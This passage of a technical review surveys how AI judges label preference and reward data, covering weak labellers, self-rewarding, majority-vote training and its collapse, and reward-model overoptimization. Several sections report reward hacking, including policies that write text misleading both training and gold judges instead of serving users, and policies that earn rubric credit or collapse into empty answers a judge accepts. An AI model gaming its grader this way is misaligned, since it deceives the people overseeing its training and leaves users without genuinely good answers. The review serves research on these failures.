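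The small labeller agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs. If the other 39.4% were random errors, then under the theory of flipped labels a developer would need about 22 times as many pairs to make up for them. Tao and Li used the same number of pairs for both kinds of label, so the disagreements cannot have acted like random errors in otherwise perfect labels.

Judged by the gold model, the labeller was right in 44.3% of its disagreements with people, so the human labels were right in at most 55.7%. Overall, the human labels were at most 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the labeller's. The answers in the disputed pairs were also close in quality. When Tao and Li asked GPT-4 ten times which answer was better, its most common choice made up 66% of its replies on average. In ten coin tosses, the more common side would make up about 62%. On pairs where people and the labeller agreed,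 GPT-4's figure was 84%.

Another test showed that little of the overall improvement depended on the labels. Tao and Li trained the 1.3-billion-parameter policy on different subsets of the labeller's choices and measured its gain over the original model.

| Pairs used for training | Agreement with people | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 60.6% | 2.61 |
| Only pairs where the labeller agreed with people | 100% | 2.56 |
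| Only pairs where it disagreed | 0% | 1.79 |

Even when every label contradicted the human choice, the policy achieved more than two thirds of the full gain. The policy had been trained to imitate the chosen answers before DPO, and the original model had not, so much of the gain probably came from learning to write a dialogue reply at all. This makes differences between judges harder to detect.

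The kind of task does not fully explain why Tao and Li saw so little effect from changing the judge, because Yin and colleagues also trained on open-ended requests and saw a large one. A more likely reason is that Tao and Li's three small labellers had all learned from human labels on the same dataset, so swapping them changed the size of the model but not the standard it had learned. GPT-4 and Yin and colleagues' judges applied their own standards. Even with human labels for only a sixteenth of the data, about 6,000 comparisons, labelling with OPT-125M gave results close to those from full human labelling. For matters of taste, a modest number of human-labelled examples may therefore be more useful than a larger judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also reports that labels from a weak model can be more effective than human annotation.

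The result may not extend to questions of fact. A tiny model can learn which style of reply people prefer, but it cannot learn a large set of facts, such as the opening date of every canal, from 6,000 comparisons.

### The distance between two answers

If one answer in a pair is far better than the other, almost any judge will pick the right one. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of pairs affects training. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models and had Qwen3-235B, a large open model, score the two that went into the pair. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO and measured its average gain on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

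| How they chose the two answers | How they labelled the pair | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Judge's scores | 4.6 points |
| Two answers that both looked strong | Judge's scores | 2.3 points |
| One that looked strong and one that looked weak | Judge's scores | 12.7 points |
| One from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B | Larger model's answer always chosen | 13.7 points |

The best result in the table used no judge and instead followed the rule that the larger model writes the better answer. This rule must sometimes be wrong, but it is usually right because the two models differ so much in size. Pairs of strong answers, which were the hardest to judge, improved the policy least. Chat contributed most to the gains, but the rule also raised the mathematics score by 5.5 points, compared with 2.4 for random pairs.

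The rule did much worse with two other training algorithms, and it requires a model that is already better than the one being trained against. When both answers in a pair come from the policy itself, as in the Suez example, there is no larger model to favour and the answers may be close in quality, so the judge's accuracy should matter more.

Melikidze and colleagues also compared several judges and found that they performed similarly on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgements. They did not compare policies trained with each judge, so similar scores may not mean that the judges are equally good for training. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with eight billion parameters, scored higher on the benchmark than the judge they had chosen, but in early experiments its labels made the policies significantly worse.

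Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case from Viswanathan and colleagues, whose judge scores answers against a checklist. This judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark, but policies trained with it were better. Like the audits, both benchmarks use fixed sets of answers, so a judge that scores well on them may not be as accurate on the policy's own answers. A checklist may also be harder to satisfy with a generally pleasing style, because each item names something the answer must contain.

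### Knowledge from a stronger model

A strong judge can improve a policy because it is more capable than the model that wrote the policy's earlier training examples. Sharma and colleagues tested this by varying the model that wrote the examples while keeping the judge the same. They took requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and trained each policy to imitate example answers to a tenth of them. For each remaining request, they had the judge choose between an answer from the model that wrote the examples and one from the policy, then trained the policy on these choices with DPO.

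When GPT-3.5 wrote the training examples and GPT-4 judged, most policies improved substantially, some by more than ten percentage points in win rate. When GPT-4 did both, its feedback added little or nothing, and the same was true when Claude did both. GPT-4 was the judge for both the GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 examples, so the gain must have depended on how much better the judge was than the model that wrote the examples. A developer who trained on GPT-3.5's examples and compared only the results with and without GPT-4's feedback would have credited the whole improvement to preference training.

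The policy also limited the gain. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on pairs built from their own answers and, separately, on pairs built from each other's. Llama reached a win rate of 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's, while Mistral reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Although the judge was the same, the two policies were 26.1 points apart when trained on their own pairs and 20.9 points apart when trained on each other's.

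A small simulation by Sharma and colleagues shows that even a judge without errors may not be enough. They imagined 100 possible answers to one question, ranked by true quality. A teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile and a policy's on the 40th. They drew 500,000 pairs from the policy and labelled them by true quality, so no judge could have labelled them more accurately. They then calculated the best policy for a reward model that had learned from these labels. It improved on the starting policy but remained worse than one that had imitated the teacher, because the starting policy had hardly ever produced a top answer for the judge to prefer.

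### Who grades the trained policy

An answer key can show whether a policy has improved on mathematics problems, but for open-ended requests, most of these studies used another model to grade the policy's responses. If the grader shares the judge's preferences, the judge will seem better than it is.

Sharma and colleagues used the same model, with the same prompt, to label the preference data and to evaluate the trained policies. This should have favoured the policies trained on the model's feedback, but they did no better than policies trained to imitate its answers. A bias shared between labelling and evaluation therefore cannot explain the result, and may have hidden a larger advantage for imitation.

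Yin and colleagues repeated their comparison with three other graders, two of them Llama models. All three preferred the policy trained on Gemma's labels to the one trained on Llama's. A preference for models from the same family therefore does not explain Gemma's success as a judge. The length-corrected advantage ranged from 6 to 16 points, depending on the grader. The graders may still share other preferences, and the study included no human evaluation that could reveal them.

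The gold reward model used for grading in Tao and Li's study may have been biased towards the small labellers over GPT-4. The small labellers were trained on the dataset's human preferences. If the gold model was trained on similar comparisons, it would reward the same preferences, and GPT-4's labels would look worse only because they reflect different ones. The results were consistent across other gold models, but those models could share the bias.

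Evaluating a trained policy with different judges can also reveal a fault that replacing the training judge would not fix. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which judges rewarded answers to medical questions for meeting the criteria in a rubric. With a weak judge, the policy increasingly earned credit for criteria it had not met. A strong judge largely prevented this. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric more accurately, and the policy had become better at meeting its criteria, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

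## When a model judges its own answers

A model that labels its own answers has no stronger judge to learn from, unlike the policies that gained most in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. It can still improve if it recognises correct answers more reliably than it produces them. For example, the policy answers the hard question from the earlier calculations correctly 20% of the time. If it judged its own answers with the same error rates as the example judge, it could train on the answers it accepted, 38% of which would be correct.

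### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this idea measurable. They have a model answer each question many times, have a judge score the answers, and keep the ones with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers they keep minus the accuracy of all the answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, the earlier formulas for preference pairs give

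$$\text{gap} = c - p = \frac{J\,p(1-p)}{a}$$

where $p$ is the success rate, $a$ the share of answers that the judge accepts and $c$ the share of accepted answers that are correct. In self-judging, J describes the model's verdicts on its own answers. The hard question above has a gap of 18 percentage points.

The gap is zero when J is zero, because the verdicts then carry no information. It is also zero when the model's answers to a question are all correct or all incorrect, because no answer is better than the others. In either case, the selected answers are right as often as the rest, so a model that learned to imitate them perfectly would be no more accurate than before. Song and colleagues show that one round of training improves accuracy by at least the gap, minus any accuracy lost by imitating the selected answers imperfectly.

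A very accurate model has little room to improve, so the paper also defines a relative gap, which is the gap on each question divided by the largest improvement possible there. With the example judge, the gap is 18 points on the hard question and 15 points on the easier one, which has a 70% success rate. The relative gap is 23% on the hard question and 51% on the easier one.

The team measured gaps in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers per question. Base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions. On mathematics problems, small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every method of judging, although they could solve some of the problems. When larger models reasoned before scoring each answer, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts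 of text. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap is linear in the logarithm of computation, so every tenfold increase in computation would add the same amount to the gap.

When different models wrote and judged the answers, a more capable judge widened the gap and a more capable writer narrowed it. Zhou and colleagues' audit also found that answers from strong writers were harder to judge. A model that judges itself becomes stronger in both roles as it grows, so the upward trend on mathematics suggests that its judging improved enough to outweigh the increased difficulty of detecting its mistakes.

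The trend did not hold for every task. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

| Model size | Factual accuracy | Factual gap, in points | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model's verdict adds little to its answer. This fits the audits, where judges did poorly on questions they could not answer. Checking a finished sudoku grid is far easier in principle than filling one in, but only models with about 70 billion parameters had a substantial gap between the two. Checking that is easy for a simple program can still be too hard for a small model.

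The gap also shrank when training was repeated. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on answers the models had selected themselves, then repeated the process with the updated models. On school mathematics, the gap was close to zero after two or three rounds for every model size. Over these rounds, the models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many attempts. They had learned to give their common correct answers more often and had lost some of the rare ones, possibly because the models could not recognise those rare answers as correct.

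### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models can sometimes verify facts they cannot recall. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a plant that cures an imaginary disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each. The models learned to verify a fact before they could recall it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall of the old ones collapsed, while verification declined more slowly. A gap between verification and recall can therefore open when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but too rarely to recall it, or when it has begun to forget it.

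Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, which gives a J of 0.68. If it judged its own answers with these error rates, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves, whereas a model's own wrong answers are already plausible to it. That difference may also explain why Song and colleagues, whose models judged their own answers, found almost no gap on factual questions. However, the two studies also used different models and facts, and Davidson and colleagues did not test whether the gap could be used for self-improvement.

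They also changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. This would do little harm when a model judges its own answers, because it no longer gives the old one. But it would produce false positives if it judged another model that still gave the old answer.

### Training the judge as well

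In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced Self-Rewarding, a method that runs repeated rounds of DPO on labels from the model being trained. The model answers a set of requests, scores its answers, and trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring ones. The updated model then writes and judges the answers for the next round, but no step directly trains it to judge better.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to fix that. The team first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers that people had ranked, so that it could act as a judge. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 requests and scored every answer 11 times on a five-point scale. The team built preference pairs from the average scores, favouring shorter answers when scores were close because the judge preferred long ones.

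The team added a third role, the meta-judge. For each request, they took the answer whose 11 scores varied most and had the model compare its own written judgments of that answer. The best and worst judgments became a preference pair for training the judge. The team trained the judge this way in the first two rounds and trained only the policy's answering in the last two.

The table gives the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark Yin and colleagues used. The Self-Rewarding column comes from their own runs, with the same preference for shorter answers.

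| | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-Rewarding gained 4.5 points in the third round but only 0.6 in the fourth, when Meta-Rewarding gained 4.0. Their final scores were closer on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, at 27.3% for Self-Rewarding and 29.1% for Meta-Rewarding, each with a margin of error of about two points. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so these results measure how highly another judge model rated the answers. The improvement on mathematics questions was slight.

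It is unclear how much the judge itself improved. On 170 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the final Meta-Rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model. With so few pairs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The meta-judge also became more biased. When it compared two judgments with different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time at first and 97.7% after one round of training. Training on these choices taught the judge to give higher scores, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. This left less room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. The meta-judge increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first, and the team says this prevented further improvement in the third round.

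Later work has mostly used meta-judges to check judgments rather than to train models over many rounds. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a system in which several models score each judgment and discard those below a threshold. This raised precision on JudgeBench by more than 15%. Another study cited in the survey found that meta-judges were about as biased as single judges, apart from a modest improvement in position bias. Silva and colleagues consider biases that models share an unsolved problem. A meta-judge cannot remove such a bias if the same model plays every role.

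### Majority vote as the judge

For questions with a short final answer, a model can label its own answers without writing verdicts. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the policy answers each question 64 times and the most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The team used GRPO to train policies on a benchmark's questions without the answer key, then tested them on the same questions.

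On AIME 2024, the majority answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct for only 37% of questions at the start of training. Yet 92% of the rewards were correct. To see how both can be true, suppose that a policy barely knows when the Suez Canal opened and answers 12 times:

| Answer | Times given | Correct reward | Reward from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1859 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1869 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
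| Nine other years, once each | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The majority label, 1859, is wrong. But the nine other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly receive zero reward, and 9 of the 12 rewards (75%) are right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It was common on AIME 2024 because the policy's wrong answers varied widely. Its most frequent answers made up only 16.6% of its output.

Training on this question makes the policy more likely to answer 1859 and less likely to give the true date, 1869, even though reward accuracy is high. The vote accepts two of the 11 wrong answers, both 1859, and rejects the only correct one, so its false positive rate is 18%, its false negative rate is 100%, and J is −0.18. GRPO then gives both 1859 answers an advantage of +2.2 and gives 1869 the same −0.4 as the other years.

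If the rewards are always right when the majority answer is right, an overall reward accuracy of 92% implies about 87% accuracy on questions where the majority is wrong. Most of the correct rewards on those questions would be zeros for wrong answers, and only wrong answers would earn a reward. Zuo and colleagues point out that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards because its mistakes are more scattered. A policy that nearly always gave a wrong answer, but a different one each time, would have almost perfect reward accuracy and almost nothing to learn from the rewards.

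TTRL still produced large gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, although Mistral-Nemo's fell from 0.8% to zero. Some of the improvement probably had little to do with correct labels. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and each answer was limited to 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, using an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones may be failing to finish its answers or format them correctly, and it can learn to finish and format them without learning any new mathematics.

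### Why self-labelling sharpens a policy

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where majority-vote training leads on a single question. Let $v$ be the share of the policy's answers that agree with the majority. If one round of training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ ran to completion, the new share $v'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{v'}{1-v'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{v}{1-v}$$

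The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor in every round, whether or not the answer is correct. With $\beta$ at 1, the share of answers giving 1859 in the Suez example would rise from 17% to 35%, 60%, 80% and 92% over four rounds, while the share giving the true date would fall from 8% to less than 1%. Actual training takes smaller steps, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, the policy ends up giving it every time. He and colleagues call this sharpening.

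The formula treats each question separately, and on that assumption a policy could end up no more accurate than its original majority vote. But training on one question can change the answers to another. In one experiment by Zuo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above its original majority vote on AMC competition problems.

He and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this time rewarding the model for being confident in its answers rather than for agreeing with the majority. They trained it separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model had originally favoured, right or wrong. They also trained it on six problems for which its most confident answers were mostly wrong. Each time, it began to solve two other problems it had got wrong before training. Becoming more confident helped on those two problems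 because the model's confident answers to them were usually correct.

### Collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among its own answers and tested it on separate competition problems. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained on correct labels. When the training set was DAPO, a collection of 17,398 difficult mathematics problems, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct labels continued to improve.

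After the collapse, the policy produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. The reward for agreement encourages this, because a policy that always gives the same answer always matches the majority. A judge with fixed standards might reject that answer for most questions, but a majority vote changes with the policy and rewards whichever answer the policy gives most often.

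He and colleagues found this hard to prevent by adjusting the training settings. They tested majority voting and four rewards for confidence, and nearly every setting eventually made the policy worse. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Some confidence rewards led to very short answers and others to repetitive ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, reward accuracy in one of the majority-vote runs fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. In another study they cite, the accuracy of the policy's sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward rose.

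*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the failure to the point where the correct answer loses its majority on a question, after which the reward discourages the correct answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round.

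Fixing the labels in advance prevents this feedback. Shafayat and colleagues labelled every question with the original model's majority answer before training and kept those labels throughout. Training became much more stable, and the policy performed about as well as it had with constantly updated labels. The labels were still wrong wherever the original majority was wrong, but they no longer changed with the policy's answers. Training on only the easiest third of the questions also delayed the collapse, probably because more of the majority answers were correct.

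The size of the training set matters too. In He and colleagues' experiments, training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer but became unstable with 512 or more. They suggest that a policy can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else, while a large set pushes it towards a general shortcut. This may be why TTRL worked on small benchmarks.

Stability does not show that the labels were right. The team also chose 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels were correct, yet the policy's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved, as some scores did in the experiments with random rewards.

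How soon a policy collapsed depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had learned from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. Across seven models, those that went longest without collapsing also tended to gain most from training on correct labels. Self-labelling therefore seems to work best for models that already judge answers accurately.

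### Training a generator and a judge together

A written check can find a mistake in the most popular answer, which a majority vote cannot do because it only counts answers. He et al. had Qwen3 models check their own solutions to Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are easier to check than to find, since checking takes a little arithmetic and no search. The models' reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge's mistakes, then recovered and stayed above 0.5 while true performance continued to rise. An instruction-following model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts tested.

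Proofs in ordinary mathematical language are much harder to check than arithmetic. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes alternately training a proof writer and a judge. The judge grades the proofs, and the writer learns to find and fix problems in its own work before submitting it. A further check, called meta-verification, looks for reported faults that do not exist. As the writer's proofs become harder to judge, the system uses more computation to check them and uses the resulting labels to improve the judge without human annotation.

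This arrangement avoids one weakness of Self-Rewarding, since the judge keeps learning as the policy improves. Extra checking can also make a judge that is right more often than not a more accurate labeller, provided its errors vary between attempts. If every check misses the same gap in a proof, the judge learns from the new labels to keep missing it. The automatic labels thus depend on the judge already being reliable enough, and that initial reliability has to come from outside the loop.

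Other systems get their signal from a program instead of a trained judge, and He and colleagues give several examples. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, trains on millions of problems translated into formal language, where software can check each proof. Absolute Zero has a model invent programming tasks and solve them, and runs the code to test the solutions. LADDER trains a model on integrals and checks its answers numerically. These programs do not become more lenient as the policy changes, but they can still check the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. Meta-Rewarding used a weaker outside signal, the human rankings its judge was trained on before the first round.

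Without an outside signal, self-judging mostly makes a policy more consistent. This is useful when the policy often finds the correct answer but does not give it reliably, and what it learns on one question can help on others. Self-judging can also narrow the range of problems the policy can solve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which training on self-generated rewards left first-attempt accuracy flat or higher, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. A policy that neither recalls nor recognises the opening date of the Suez Canal cannot learn it by grading its own guesses. Checking a small share of the labels against an outside source can recover much of what self-judging misses.

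## Long training runs: what happens when the policy learns the judge's mistakes

Plesner and colleagues' small code-reading judge kept giving higher rewards while the policy's true score fell. They could see the fall because they measured the true score with unit tests. No such tests exist for an essay or a medical explanation, so researchers who want to follow a policy through a long training run add a second, stronger judge. The policy learns only from the training judge's labels. The stronger judge, called the gold judge, scores the policy's answers at intervals, and the researchers treat its scores as the truth. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the gold scores fall, they conclude that the policy is exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

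### The gold-judge design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. It ranked 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Each smaller model then acted as the judge for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

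The small judges' scores kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the team found that this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point (it is the square root of the KL divergence between the two). The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the judge's mistakes eat into it. The slope of this curve is zero at

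$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

where the gold score reaches its peak of $\beta d^*$. A larger judge left $\alpha$ almost unchanged but lowered $\beta$, so the peak came later and was higher. The effect can be large. With $\alpha$ at 1, for example, halving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 20 and raises it from 1.4 to 5.0. But the curve always turns down eventually, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance the policy is back at its starting score. According to this formula, a better judge raises the ceiling and postpones the decline without preventing it.

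Random error alone would not produce a decline in true quality. If the judge's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the gain in the judge's score (half, if the noise varies as much as true quality does), so the two rise together. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the decline mainly to the policy's answers shifting away from those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge will keep rewarding length after the policy has passed the point where extra length helps.

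A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall outside reinforcement learning, in direct preference training, which has no separate reward model.

### Similar agreement, different outcomes

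*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, applied the design to newer judges. The gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation) and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. Each judge then supplied the rewards for policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B and trained for up to 1,200 steps.

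The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Outcome for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Gold scores fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Gold scores fell |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Gold scores fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Gold scores fell |
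| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | More reward hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but short of high effort on average |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | High gold scores |

Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, but every policy's gold score was declining by the end. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak gold score, as in the 2022 experiments. The team tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none prevented the decline. Rubrics that the gold judge wrote for each request did not prevent it either, although they gave the 14B judge the highest agreement in the table.

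The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning before scoring. Longer reasoning improved both agreement with the gold judge and the policies' gold scores, but agreement does not explain the difference in outcomes. The distilled 4B judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B judge did, but only the 4B judge produced policies that the gold judge rated highly at the end. The two 8B judges with agreement of 86.0 also had different effects on their policies.

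### When the gold judge is wrong too

When policies were trained with the high-effort judges, their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read 100 examples from a Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found that it consistently wrote text that misled the judge about the quality of its answer, rather than doing what users asked. The text also misled the gold judge, even though its instructions already included a warning about such text. Rewriting those instructions several times to target this behaviour did not help.

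The same policy then scored 89.6% on the creative writing requests in version 2 of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers to a request. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% on these and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. The policy scored 39.1% on the harder requests. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. This second policy also relied on misleading text. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level on the benchmark.

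Distillation may have made it easier for the policy to fool the gold judge. A small judge trained to reason like the gold judge probably shares some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one can often exploit the other. But GPT-4.1 was not used to train these judges, and the text misled it too. Kohli's audit found that the votes of nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, which suggests why a judge from another developer offers only limited protection.

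This makes a rising gold score weaker evidence than a falling one. A falling score means the gold judge penalised something that the training judge missed, but a rising score may mean either that the policy improved or that it exploited a mistake both judges make. In this experiment, the slow early rise could have been genuine improvement, but the late jump was at least partly deception. The results therefore do not establish that reasoning judges train better policies, even though the policies trained with them had by far the best gold scores.

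An answer key avoids this problem where one exists. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using judges that saw no reference answer. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. Even correct rewards raised the larger policy's accuracy by only 5.4 points and gave the smaller one no detectable improvement, so there was little to gain in this setting. Still, the rise in acceptance shows that the judges' own scores would have been a misleading measure of progress.

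Another check is to reword the policy's answers and score them again, which doesn't require a stronger judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers trained a policy against a model that scores reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain had depended on wording.

### Why accuracy measured before training is a poor guide

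In their 2022 experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size. This gave some hope that a test before training could predict how far a policy could improve against a judge. But their judges all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold labels, and the pattern does not seem to hold for judges built in different ways. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on several benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy earned steadily rising rewards from each, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

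The *RewardBench 2* paper (2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary for good reinforcement learning but not sufficient. It found that benchmark accuracy was more informative about best-of-N selection than about reinforcement learning. This is probably because best-of-N chooses among answers from an unchanged policy, whereas reinforcement learning produces new kinds of answer.

A rare mistake can also matter far more in training than in a test. Suppose a judge always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and one answer in 1,000 is of that kind. A test on 738 answers, the number Liu and colleagues used, has a 48% chance of containing none of them. Even if it contains one or two, they will barely affect the measured accuracy. A training run that samples 76,800 answers would contain about 77, plus any increase caused by the rewards. GRPO also gives extra weight to an answer when it is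 the only one accepted in its group.

The policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistake only after it produces an answer that triggers it, as Egashira and colleagues' experiments with built-in errors also showed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which tests whether measurements taken before training can predict the errors a policy will exploit, includes a run of that length. The judge in this run was a positive control, meaning it had a weakness that a policy should be able to exploit. The policy produced only five answers of the kinds that would trigger the weakness in 76,800 attempts, and it never began to exploit the judge. A judge's accuracy figure does not account for how likely the policy is to find each weakness.

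Chance also affects whether a run collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a policy on mathematics problems ten times against a yes-or-no judge, varying only the random seed. The judge's initial accuracy was the same in all ten runs, but five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The policy settled on these answers within about 170 steps.

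A judge's ability still matters. In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones were generally fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations). Within a model family, the larger judge also held up better, but size was a poor guide across families. On Wang's scale of how deeply a judge is fooled, judges with seven to eight billion parameters levelled off anywhere between 0.37 and 0.85. A blind test on three further judges, using predictions made before training, was inconclusive.

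### Judge error and rubric error

A gold score can fall because the judge applies its instructions badly, or because the instructions omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The policy earned credit for every criterion the judge marked as met. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold judge.

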